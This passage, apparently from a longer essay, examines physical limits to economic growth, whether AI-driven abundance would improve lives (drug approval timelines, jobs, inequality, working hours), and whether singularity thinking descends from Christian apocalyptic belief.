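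Nuclear fusion would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the planet has to radiate into space. If energy use kept growing and the energy came from sources other than sunlight, Murphy's formula for the Earth's temperature implies that waste heat alone would warm the surface by about 1°C after 200 years, 9°C after 300 and 65°C after 400.

Murphy's calculation shows only that energy use on Earth could not keep growing at its historical rate for even another five centuries. He did not mean it as a forecast, and he pointed out that growth has already slowed over the past fifty years and that a stable population would slow it further.

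### Expansion at the speed of light

Leaving Earth solves the heat problem, but travel takes time. Suppose a civilisation already uses the Sun's whole output and then expands in every direction at the speed of light, the fastest that physics allows. After t years it has reached a sphere with a radius of t light-years. The volume is proportional to t³, so

growth rate of the volume = 3/t.

The volume grows by 3% a year after 100 years, 0.3% after 1,000 years and 0.03% after 10,000 years. The rate falls below 2.3% after 130 years and keeps falling towards zero.

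The civilisation can draw on its surplus of stars for a while after that. Near the Sun there are about three stars per thousand cubic light-years. Even if each were as bright as the Sun and the civilisation captured all its light on arrival, demand for energy growing tenfold each century would overtake supply after about 650 years, when the civilisation had reached some 3.5 million stars. The rest of the galaxy's 100 billion stars would still be out of reach, since light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Over much longer periods, the accelerating expansion of the universe carries most other galaxies permanently beyond reach, so even this slowing growth eventually stops.

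### Whether value can grow without energy

Economic output is not a physical quantity, so a limit on energy does not obviously limit it. Murphy argues that it does, as follows:

1. The use of energy and materials must eventually stop growing.
2. If the economy keeps growing, all the growth must then come from activities that need no additional resources.
3. If physical goods make up half of the economy when their growth stops, and total output grows tenfold a century, they make up 5% after a hundred years and 0.5% after two hundred.
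4. Food, energy and materials would then be almost free.
5. But people cannot live without them and the supply is limited, so their price cannot fall that far. Anyone could buy up the whole supply and raise the price.
6. The physical share of the economy therefore has a floor, and when it reaches the floor, growth stops.

The economist Noah Smith replied on his blog Noahpinion that air is also limited and essential, but it is free and nobody tries to buy it all. If someone tried, the price would rise until they had to stop, and they would probably lose money. He also thought people could keep getting richer in virtual goods, which take little energy to produce.

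Smith is right that essential goods can be cheap, but air is free because there is more of it than anyone wants. Energy would be different if people were using all they could get and still wanted more. The outcome would then depend on how easily other things could replace energy. This is the elasticity of substitution, which also determines how much slow tasks hold back automation.

Resilience's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), Murphy's account of a dinner conversation with an economist, puts energy at roughly 10% of economic output. Suppose the amount of energy stays fixed while everything else becomes ever more abundant. The formula for weak links then gives these results:

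| Elasticity | Energy's share of spending | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Rises towards 100% | 2.2 times today's |
| 0.5 | Rises towards 100% | 10 times today's |
| 0.75 | Rises towards 100% | 1,000 times today's |
| 1 | Stays at 10% | No limit |
| 2 | Falls towards zero | No limit |

Murphy's last step is therefore mistaken. With an elasticity of 1, energy's share never falls below 10%, but output keeps growing at nine-tenths of the rate of everything else. If the elasticity is below 1, his conclusion holds, though for a different reason. Energy becomes so expensive that it takes up nearly all spending.

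The elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs probably won't stay the same. People can replace some energy fairly easily, for instance by insulating houses or holding meetings by video. Substitution gets harder as equipment approaches its physical limits. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum, and heating a litre of water by one degree always takes about 4,184 joules. If the elasticity eventually falls well below 1, output has a ceiling, but nobody knows how high it is.

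Virtual goods have more room to grow before they reach physical limits. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. Nvidia's RTX 4090 uses about 240 million times that much for an 8-bit operation. Each operation involves many bits, so the real gap is smaller, but even the full gap would close in about 70 years if efficiency doubled every two and a half years. Computers that avoid erasing bits could in principle use even less energy, and better programs could make each operation more valuable.

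Even so, endless exponential growth in value is hard to make sense of. At 2% a year, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. The galaxy has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support more than three economies the size of today's. No law of physics directly forbids this, because value is not a physical quantity, but it is unclear what people could be getting more of.

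Murphy and Smith disagree less than their tone suggests. Smith accepts that energy use cannot grow forever, and says economists' long-run models cover decades rather than millennia. He expects growth to end when people learn to change their desires and no longer want more. Murphy concedes that quality of life might keep improving for thousands of years with fixed energy use, though he doubts it could do so at 2% a year. Their practical disagreement is about timing. Murphy expects energy use to peak, possibly within decades, as fossil fuels run down. Whether he is right depends on how quickly and cheaply other sources can replace them, which cannot be determined from thermodynamics.

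### The dispute over The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a computer model of population, farming, industry, non-renewable resources and pollution. In most runs, population and industry collapsed before 2100. Doubling the resources, recycling heavily and controlling pollution did not prevent a reversal. Only strict limits on births and industrial output, starting in 1975, prevented it. Growth overshoots its limits in the model because the damage it causes appears decades later, when it is too late to slow down gradually.

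Christopher Freeman and his colleagues at the University of Sussex answered in 1973 with *Thinking about the Future*, which appeared outside Britain as *Models of Doom*. They objected that many of the data were guesses, and that the model let population and industry grow exponentially but allowed technology only one-off improvements. When they also let resource supplies and pollution control improve by 1% or 2% a year, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

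MacNeil (2025), in *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity*, accuses the Sussex group of building faith in technology into its mathematics, and of holding the data to a standard of precision that the American team had rejected. The first charge is partly fair, since resources cannot improve by 2% a year forever. But the improvement needed to last only about 130 years to avoid a collapse before 2100. Each group had assumed its answer, so neither model could show whether the improvement would last that long.

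Later data have not settled the question. Do the Math's *Watching Population Bomb* cites a 2020 comparison by the researcher Gaya Herrington as evidence that the world is following the run with doubled resources, in which population starts to fall before 2050. But Herrington found that a run with rapid technological progress and a much gentler decline fitted the data about equally well. Like S-curves with low and high ceilings, the two runs look similar at first and differ mainly after the period she could check.

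### How much room is left

Ending material scarcity would take much less energy than these limits allow. An average American uses about 10 kilowatts, counting industry and transport. If all 8.3 billion people used that much, the world would need 83 terawatts, less than five times today's total. By Murphy's figures, solar panels covering just over 1% of the world's land could supply that. Physics also allows for much more intelligence, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts.

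Explosive growth would quickly use up this room, which could last for centuries if growth were slow. At 30% a year, energy use would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth in 35 years. If Roodman's explosion happened and energy use grew anywhere near as fast as output, growth in energy use would have to slow down or move into space within a few decades. Even in space, the speed of light would end exponential growth within centuries.

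## Whether more technology means better lives

Physics leaves plenty of room to end material scarcity, but that doesn't guarantee that people would live well. Techno-utopians assume they would, and the assumption has three steps:

1. More capable technology creates abundance, so that food, housing, medicine and most other goods become cheap and plentiful.
2. The abundance reaches everyone, or nearly everyone.
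3. People who have it live good lives.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones succeed. A cheap cure for malaria might never reach the poorest families, and an heir with every comfort can still be miserable.

### The promises

At the start of the Great Depression, the British economist John Maynard Keynes (1930), in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher a century later. People would work only about fifteen hours a week, mostly to satisfy their old habit of working. He assumed no major wars and no large increase in population. Keynes was much less sure that this wealth would make people's lives better. Once people no longer had to struggle for subsistence, he wrote, mankind would be "deprived of its traditional purpose", and he expected something like a general nervous breakdown.

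In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) expresses no such doubts. He equates growth with progress, believes that more technology can solve any material problem, and wants all physical goods to become as cheap as pencils. He proposes raising everyone's energy use to the level of rich countries and then multiplying it by 1,000. If that level were the American one, the total would be 83,000 terawatts, about half of all the sunlight reaching Earth. Murphy's formula implies that if nuclear power supplied this energy, as Andreessen proposes, waste heat would warm the surface by about 35°C.

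In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman asked readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing halving in price every two years for decades. After twenty years, they would be about 1,000 times cheaper. He reasoned that labour accounts for much of the cost of most goods, and that AI would do more and more of that labour. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he expected whole classes of jobs to disappear, but thought the world would get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they had never been able to afford.

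Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is more specific and more cautious. It predicts that within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan to about 150 years. Amodei is less confident that poor countries would catch up, and he sees no strong reason to think that AI would favour peace or democracy. His later essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) calls it "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough to handle the power AI would give it.

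### Two centuries of improvement

Keynes's income forecast has already come true. Since 1930, output per person has grown roughly fivefold in Britain and sevenfold in the United States, despite a world war and a fourfold increase in world population. Growth didn't have to accelerate for this to happen, because 1.4% a year produces a fourfold increase over a century, and 2.1% an eightfold one.

The worldwide record is even more impressive. Life expectancy at birth rose from about 32 years in 1900 to about 73 now. More than a third of children born in 1900 died before age five, compared with fewer than 4% today. The share of people living in extreme poverty fell from about 43% in 1990 to about 10% now, by the World Bank's current standard of $3 a day, adjusted for differences in prices.

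This is the best evidence techno-utopians have, and it supports the second step as well as the first. A few billionaires can raise a country's average income, but they can hardly affect its average lifespan. Child mortality could not have fallen this far if only the rich had benefited.

It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to technology. In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston compared income and life expectancy across countries in the 1930s and the 1960s. People in richer countries lived longer in both periods, but life expectancy at any given income was considerably higher in the 1960s. He attributed between 75% and 90% of the gain in life expectancy to causes other than rising income. Poor countries had adopted vaccines, insecticides and other ways to control disease without first becoming rich. Preston's result counts against Andreessen's belief that everything good follows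 from growth, but it still supports the case for technology.

Medicine does not deserve all the credit either. The British physician Thomas McKeown pointed out that most of the fall in tuberculosis deaths in England and Wales came before the late 1940s, when doctors first had an effective drug. He credited better food, while some historians credited sewers and clean water, which town councils had to approve and pay for. In 2005 the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller estimated that filtering and chlorinating water explained nearly half of the fall in mortality in large American cities between 1900 and 1936. But in 2022 Mark Anderson and two colleagues re-examined the question using more cities and found that neither water treatment nor the other public health measures they studied had contributed much.

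Better lives often depend on both technology and political decisions, so part of this dispute rests on a false choice between them. Chlorination saves lives only once a city builds the waterworks. The steep fall in Chinese poverty began when the government let farmers sell their surplus crops, and better seeds and fertiliser then helped them grow more. Costa Ricans live slightly longer than Americans on about a third of the income, so countries with access to much the same technology can get very different results from it.

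### Why a new drug still takes years

The boldest current promises concern medicine. Mion (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*, reports that Amodei expected this to take five to ten years. In a video quoted by Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, though in another video he allowed for fifteen years. Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called the timeline impossible, according to Constantin (2026), in *Can AI cure cancer?*

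In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades. He infers that human scientists would eliminate most cancer this century even without AI, and that AI could speed up the work. At 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 87% over a century, and the 95% reduction he thinks possible would take 148 years. Much of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster laboratory research would not repeat.

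The drug rentosertib shows how much time AI has saved so far. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Insilico took about 18 months to get from the protein to a candidate drug, a stage that often takes three or four years. Human trials began in 2021. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those on the most successful dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on a placebo lost 20.

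In September 2026 Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, normally the last stage before approval. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if all goes well. The whole process would then have taken about a decade, perhaps two years less than it would have without AI.

Phase 3 takes so long partly because lung capacity declines slowly in this disease. Researchers usually follow each patient for a year, and recruiting hundreds of patients takes even longer. Testing safety also requires many patients. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about one patient in 1,000.

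Amodei blames some of these delays on bureaucracy, but says much of the slowness comes from having to test drugs that barely work. The statistics support this, because the number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size. If a trial of a weak drug needs 400 patients in each group, a drug with four times the effect needs only 25.

Amodei's example of a fast approval is the Covid vaccines, which took nine months by his count. But their main trials enrolled tens of thousands of people each, and they finished quickly because so many volunteers caught the virus within months. A trial of a drug against ageing would take much longer to show whether it works. Amodei acknowledges this problem too, and hopes better laboratory models will predict the results.

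In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that drug candidates typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. He wants regulators to prepare to accept AI simulations in place of some tests, and to let early signs of benefit, such as changes in the blood, substitute for evidence of longer life. This could save years, but early signs can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, expecting to prevent deaths. A large trial then found that more than twice as many patients died on the drugs as on a placebo.

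If AI designed a cure for every major disease tomorrow, doctors could prescribe the cures from about 2034 at the present pace of approval, but only if each one worked the first time. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. AI might greatly reduce that failure rate, but cures for most chronic diseases still look likely to take at least a decade.

### Who gets the gains

Andreessen bases his confidence in the second step on an estimate by William Nordhaus that innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create. The rest goes to everyone else, mostly through lower prices. The estimate is an average for American business in the second half of the twentieth century, and nobody knows whether it will hold for AI. Even if it does, it doesn't measure how the other 98% is divided. If an invention creates $10 trillion of value and its few owners keep 2%, they share $200 billion, while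 340 million Americans could receive an average of about $29,000 each. Most people would be much better off, but inequality would rise sharply.

Andreessen also argues that technology raises wages by raising productivity. But wages depend on how much an additional worker adds to output, while productivity statistics measure average output per worker. A machine that does most of a factory's work can raise the average even if an additional worker would then add almost nothing. The economic historian Robert Allen found that between 1780 and 1840, during the Industrial Revolution, British output per worker rose by 46% but real wages by only 12%. From 1840 to 1900 wages rose faster than output. So Andreessen is right about the long run, but the sixty years of slow wage growth lasted longer than most people's working lives.

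The fear that the gains will go to the owners is stronger for AI than for earlier machines, because AI may replace people in many kinds of work at once. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who expects rich people to use AI to replace workers, making a few people much richer and most people poorer. He blames capitalism, not AI. Capital's share of American income has already been rising for decades. Workers won much of their share of past gains through strikes and votes, but striking gives them no leverage if employers don't need them.

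Andreessen answers that comparative advantage guarantees high employment. Even if machines do everything better, their lead will be smaller in some tasks, and it is more profitable to leave those to people. The principle implies that people would have something to trade, but it doesn't guarantee a wage they could live on. In the early twentieth century, the United States had about 26 million horses and mules. Tractors and lorries made their work worth less than their feed, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left. People, unlike horses, can vote and own shares, so their fate depends much more on politics. Amodei also expects comparative advantage to protect jobs for a while, but thinks it will stop doing so once AI becomes cheap and capable enough.

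So far, AI has affected employment much less than Dario Amodei warned. In May 2025 he said that it could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). A year later he had softened his warning (Lichtenberg, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, 2026). In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Fortune, 2026).

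A less reassuring report, published in November 2026 by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, estimates that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which fits the earlier finding that young workers in exposed occupations have fared worse.

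McCrory's conclusion is compatible with this report. People who don't get an office job may take another kind of job, and 1.5 million is less than 1% of the American labour force. AI is also only one possible cause of the decline, which began five months after the release of ChatGPT, when few firms had reorganised their work around it and interest rates had just risen steeply. The evidence suggests weaker hiring, which is far from the mass unemployment Amodei described, though his five-year period runs until 2030.

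The optimists disagree about what governments should do if jobs disappear permanently. In 2021 Altman proposed taxing large companies and privately owned land at 2.5% of their value each year and dividing the proceeds equally among adults. He estimated that within a decade 250 million Americans would each receive $13,500 a year, or about $3.4 trillion in total. A payment of $13,500 was barely above the official poverty line for a person living alone, so it could replace a salary only if prices also fell as he imagined.

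In June 2026 Amodei warned of an economy stuck on "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality". He recommended insurance for people who have to take lower-paid jobs, tax incentives for firms that keep their staff and, if necessary, a basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI’s impact on work* (2026) likewise treats sharing the gains, rather than stimulating growth, as the central problem. Andreessen rejects a universal basic income altogether because he thinks it would turn people into "zoo animals", but this position depends on his certainty that there will always be jobs.

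Sharing the gains between countries may be harder still. *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a dream scenario in which poor countries grow by 20% a year and sub-Saharan Africa reaches China's present income per person in five to ten years. Starting from Amodei's figure of $2,000 a year, reaching that income would take about ten years if the region's population stayed constant, and about twelve if it kept growing at its present rate. No large region has ever grown nearly that fast, and Amodei says the scenario would not happen by default.

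### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Keynes was right about income but wrong about working hours. The average American worker worked about 2,300 hours a year in 1929 and works about 1,800 now. The fifteen-hour week Keynes predicted would be 780 hours a year, so Americans have gone only a third of the way there. Germans, who have some of the shortest hours in the rich world, average about 26 hours a week over the year.

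Americans could afford the shorter week. If they cut their hours to 780 a year and produced as much per hour as they do now, they would still have about three times the average income of 1930. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames inequality for the continued long hours, because hours stopped falling in the 1980s and the well-off have taken most of the productivity gains since then. This helps explain why poorly paid people still work long hours. But well-paid Americans, who could most easily afford to work less, now tend to work longer hours than poorly paid ones.

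Keynes himself offered another explanation. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever others have, from the desire to be better off than others, which might never be satisfied. If everyone works longer to afford a better house than the neighbours, they all give up leisure without getting ahead of one another. But people also want things that did not exist in 1930, such as antibiotics and cheap flights, and few employers offer a fifteen-hour week to those who would prefer one. Workers have instead taken some of their leisure later in life. More than half of American men over 65 worked in 1930, compared with about a quarter now.

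### Whether richer people are happier

O'Neill and colleagues belong to the post-growth school of economics, which holds that extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs. The share of Americans who call themselves very happy has not risen since surveys began in 1972, although output per person has more than doubled. But at any given time, richer Americans tend to be happier than poorer ones. In 2023 the psychologists Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reported that happiness kept rising with income for most Americans, and levelled off at around $100,000 a year only among the unhappiest fifth.

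Keynes's distinction could reconcile these results, since a rise in everyone's income makes no one richer relative to their neighbours. Extra money also helps less as people get richer. Happiness rises by roughly the same amount each time income doubles, so an extra $20,000 raises happiness about as much in a household earning $20,000 as an extra $200,000 does in one earning $200,000. If so, abundance would do far more good by reaching the poor than by making the rich richer.

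In *Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?* (1987), the American historian Leo Marx argued that people had stopped asking what technology was for. Thomas Jefferson and Benjamin Franklin saw science and machines as a means to a free and just republic. Jefferson wanted Americans to keep buying manufactured goods from Europe, because he feared factories would make workers dependent on their employers. He thought happiness and stable government would make up for the cost of shipping. By the 1840s, politicians such as Daniel Webster were celebrating the railway as progress in itself. Marx concluded that better technology can mean progress, but only if people first decide what they want to progress towards.

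Andreessen's statement that growth is progress is a pure example of the later view, because it rules out the possibility that growth could be bad. But Marx somewhat idealises the founders when he contrasts the two views. Jefferson's republic depended on slavery, and he later accepted that America needed factories. People also don't need a complete theory of the good society to recognise that fewer children dying is an improvement.

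People agree less about technology that goes beyond curing disease. Amodei hopes that people will be able to control their weight, appearance, reproduction and other biological processes, which he calls "biological freedom". Torres argues that this reveals his real goal, to replace human beings with a supposedly superior species, and that his talk of cures is marketing. The passage is weak evidence for such a strong charge, since Amodei published it openly and wanting people to have more choice is different from wanting to replace them. But someone could welcome every cure he promises and still reject the biological freedom he hopes will follow.

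### With nothing left to do

Keynes worried about what people would do with their freedom, and thought that most wealthy people of his time had "failed disastrously" to solve this problem. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers an extreme version of it, in which humanity avoids catastrophe, shares the gains fairly and builds machines that do everything better than people can.

Losing paid work would be the smaller part of the problem, because people could turn to exercise, study or bringing up children. But much of what people do in their free time also serves a purpose that technology could achieve without them, a problem Bostrom calls deep redundancy. A drug could keep them fit without exercise, a brain implant might supply knowledge without study, and a robot might even comfort and teach their children better than they could.

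He thinks life could still be very good. People could have far more pleasure and richer experiences, and could do things for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to get a ball into a hole using only a club. Some real purposes would survive too, such as honouring a dead friend's wishes, which a machine could not do for them. Amodei's answer is similar. He enjoys swimming and video games although others are much better at them, and he thinks meaning comes mostly from relationships.

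One objection is that artificial purposes lack what many people value most about being useful, which is that someone would be worse off without their help. A golfer has a goal, but no one depends on her reaching it the way patients depend on a nurse. Bostrom could reply that people would still need one another as friends. That reply works only as long as people prefer human company, and a machine that makes a better nurse might also make a better friend.

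## Whether the singularity is a religious idea

An end to death, want and compulsory work is close to what many religions promise, and critics often dismiss the singularity as a religion in disguise. The label combines three charges:

1. The visions descend from Christian belief.
2. They have the structure of Christian belief.
3. People hold them on faith, without adequate evidence.

Each charge needs different evidence, and each could be true without the others. An idea that began in a monastery may be correct, and people can believe on faith in something that has no connection with Christianity. Some believers welcome the comparison. In *Technological Singularity as Religious Ideology*, Lincoln Cannon (2011) wrote that the singularity is not a religion but is compatible with religious views.

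### Löwith and Blumenberg on progress

The German philosopher Karl Löwith, in *Meaning in History* (1949), gave the charge of descent its classic form. He summarised his argument in a short paper, *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*:

1. Greek and Roman thinkers saw history as cyclical. The historian Polybius thought he could predict a state's decline because constitutions change in a fixed order.
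2. Jews and Christians expected history to end in judgment and salvation. They could therefore interpret earlier events as steps towards a single goal.
3. In the eighteenth century Voltaire replaced God's will with human reason, and providence with progress. But the idea of progress still implied that the whole course of history would reach a fulfilment in the future.
4. The belief in progress therefore depends on the religion it opposed.

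Löwith concluded that modern people who hope for a better world are "still Jews and Christians", however little they think of themselves that way.

Another German philosopher, Hans Blumenberg, raised several objections in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966; English translation 1983). In Christian doctrine God ends history from outside, whereas people who believe in progress extend something that is already happening. By the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians also tended to dread the Last Judgment more than they looked forward to it, so it is hard to see how their expectation could have turned into a belief in progress.

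Blumenberg thought the idea of progress had more ordinary sources. Astronomers could measure slow movements in the sky more accurately as the time between observations grew, so each generation could improve on the last by following a shared method. In literature and art, seventeenth-century writers argued that they could equal the ancients instead of merely imitating them. People later generalised from these cases to technology, society and finally the whole of history.

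Blumenberg thought Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole means, a question the Greeks had not asked. When the Christian answer lost its credibility, philosophers still felt obliged to answer the question, so they stretched the modest idea that knowledge and skill can improve into a law covering all of history. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation" because a new idea takes over the position that an old one has left empty.

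Löwith replied in 1968 that moving a hope from the next world into this one is what "secularise" means. Juan Torbidoni sides with Löwith in *Secularization, a valid category?* (2020), arguing that Blumenberg treated the thesis as an accusation of theft and so demanded proof that modern thought had taken over some Christian idea unchanged. Löwith needed only to show that the expectation of a future fulfilment had survived.

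This defence works against the objection that God acts from outside history. It is less successful against Blumenberg's alternative history, because if astronomers could see their measurements improving, they didn't need a belief in the Last Judgment to expect further improvement. Löwith's thesis better explains why anyone would think that all of history leads to a fulfilment. Condorcet, for example, could not have learned from any record of scientific discoveries that war would cease.

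Kurzweil's work contains both kinds of claim. An engineer from any culture could have drawn his chart of computing prices. But as Fisher and Severini point out, he also calls the growth of order in the universe "the ultimate story of our world", and the Singularity our destiny. Computing prices are not evidence about the purpose of the universe, so this looks very much like reoccupation. The Singularity is also closer to the Christian end of the world than Condorcet's gradual progress, because it arrives within a few years and divides history in two.

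### Religion among the engineers

The American historian David Noble, in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), proposed a more direct line of descent from religion, through the inventors themselves. The Frailest Thing's *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code* quotes his explanation that he meant the title "literally and historically", because technology and religion had evolved together.

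According to Felix Stalder's review of *The Religion of Technology*, Noble begins in the ninth century with the philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who taught that the practical arts could help people recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost. Christians before him had usually sought God by withdrawing from the world. Noble follows Erigena's idea through medieval brotherhoods, Francis Bacon and the settlers of America to four modern projects: nuclear weapons, space travel, genetic engineering and AI. His evidence includes Buzz Aldrin, who took communion in the lunar module after landing, and Hans Moravec, who wrote that with enough copies of a mind in different places, "our permanent death would be unlikely".

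Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, suspected that Noble had mistaken a later justification for the original motive. In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, he argued that people wanted better technology for its own sake and then justified it in whatever terms their culture accepted. Medieval thinkers interested in science had to present their work as godly, or others might suspect them of magic. Barnes also complained that Noble never established what proportion of engineers and astronauts connected their work with their religion. About nine in ten Americans called themselves Christian in the 1960s, so one would expect to find devout astronauts whatever the reasons for the space programme. Stalder found the chapter on nuclear weapons the weakest, since the Second World War left little room for other motives.

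Moravec's remark about permanent death is not specifically Christian either. In the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which is older than the Bible, a king searches for a way to avoid dying. Noble shows that religious hopes inspired some important people, but not that technology would have developed very differently without those hopes.

The closest Christian counterpart to the singularity comes from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist. *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, argues that matter has organised itself into ever more complex and conscious forms. Teilhard believed that human thought now formed a layer around the Earth, which he called the noosphere. He expected that as people became more closely connected, their minds would converge on a supreme consciousness, the Omega Point, which he identified with Christ.

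Kurzweil's last epoch, in which intelligence fills the universe, is similar to Teilhard's Omega, but Omega already exists and draws evolution towards itself. Kurzweil, who answered "Not yet" when asked in a documentary whether God exists, expects people and machines to build whatever comes closest to a god.

Fisher and Severini mention a possible direct link between Teilhard and the singularity movement. One candidate is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's book. This makes some influence plausible but doesn't show that Kurzweil or Vinge took the idea from Teilhard.

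### What an idea's origin can show

Even if Löwith and Noble were right about everything, it would not follow that the singularity is a false prediction. Concluding that a claim is false because of its origin is the genetic fallacy.

The work of the astronomer Johannes Kepler shows why the inference fails. He believed that God had designed the heavens on mathematical principles. This belief led him to propose in 1596 that the five regular solids, such as the cube, fix the spacing of the planets, which is false. It also led him in 1619 to the correct law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. Only measurements of the planets could show which idea was right.

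*Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, concerns Nikolai Fedorov, a Russian Christian thinker who wanted science to raise the dead. A commenter called Normal_Anomaly argued there that Fedorov's religion matters to an assessment of modern transhumanism only if transhumanists still share his mistaken beliefs.

The idea's origins do matter if people raised in a Christian culture would have found the singularity convincing whatever the evidence showed, because the number of believers is then not evidence that they are right. Critics are also justified in looking harder at the parts of the vision that resemble an older hope and go beyond the data, such as raising the dead, than at parts like the falling price of computing.

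### The shape of an apocalypse

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the scholar of religion Robert Geraci (2010) compared the writings of Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses, such as the Book of Revelation. These texts describe a world divided between good and evil, in which God will soon intervene and the faithful will then receive purified bodies and live in a new kingdom. Geraci argued that popular books on AI have the same structure, although their writers mostly reject the God of the Bible.

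*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) quotes a passage from Moravec's *Robot* (1999) that is a good test of whether the singularity is a religious idea. In it, robots spread through space in what begins as a "physical affair" but will leave behind "a subtler world, with less action and even more thought". The table compares the apocalypses with this passage and the rest of the vision.

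| Element | Ancient apocalypse | Moravec or Kurzweil | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided world | Evil powers make good people suffer | Minds depend on slow, mortal bodies | Partly: the trouble is biological, not moral |
| Imminent change | God will soon defeat evil | Machines will soon surpass people | Well on timing, badly on the cause |
| Purified bodies | The saved receive glorified bodies | People copy their minds into machines | Partly: the machine body is temporary |
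| Transcendent realm | An eternal kingdom free of evil | Minds live in cyberspace and turn the cosmos into a computer | Well |
| Return of the dead | God raises them | Computers simulate them in detail | Well |
| Judgment | God separates the righteous from the wicked | None | Not at all |

Moravec's passage has no judgment, which is a large difference because in Revelation the judgment decides who enters the new world. The passage has no saints or sinners, and on its own it contains no promise to human beings. Also, God simply makes all things new in Revelation, while Moravec's robots have to travel through space and rebuild matter piece by piece.

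The bodies differ more than the word "purified" suggests. Paul told the Corinthians that the dead would rise with transformed bodies, while Moravec and Kurzweil expect that people will eventually need no physical body. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Geraci includes in the movement, instead thinks people will keep their bodies and add computers to their brains.

Broad similarities to apocalyptic religion are easy to find, even in public health. In 1967 the World Health Organization began an intensified campaign to eradicate smallpox. It divided the world into infected and disease-free countries, promised a great change within ten years, altered people's bodies to protect them from the disease, and looked forward to a world without an ancient evil. The plan can be explained without the Book of Revelation, and its resemblance to apocalyptic belief did not stop it from succeeding. The last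 natural case occurred in 1977.

More specific similarities are harder to attribute to coincidence. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) points out that Revelation and Moravec both describe the end in two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on Earth for a thousand years before God creates the New Jerusalem. Moravec expects robots to give people a life of comfortable leisure, which he compares to the Garden of Eden, before minds leave biology behind.

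Geraci's comparison helps explain why certain promises appear together. Faster computers do not imply that people can copy their minds, that anyone will bring back the dead or that the universe has a purpose, yet the same books make all of these claims. Authors who grew up in a Christian culture and their readers may have found the combination natural. A simpler explanation is that people everywhere fear death and miss those who have died, so priests and engineers make similar promises for similar reasons. Comparing Moravec with Revelation cannot settle which explanation is better, so one has to look at how people outside Christian cultures imagine intelligent machines.

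The comparison with religion also doesn't show how capable machines will become. Geraci doubts the predictions, but on technological grounds that don't depend on the comparison. In *Engineering Prophecies*, he argues that a program that can answer emails is still a very long way from a godlike machine.

### Belief without evidence

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, made the charge of faith with two co-authors in a chapter of *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection edited by Amnon Eden, James Moor and colleagues. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

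1. The singularity would be enormously important, but nobody has seen it and it is remote in time. The miracles of Christian doctrine have the same features.
2. A rational person believes in such an event only because of a strong deductive argument or good empirical evidence.
3. An argument is only as strong as its weakest step. The argument of Good and Chalmers starts from the premise that human-level AI will exist, which is not certain. If human minds can carry out computations that are impossible for ordinary computers, it is false.
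4. The empirical evidence is inadequate too.
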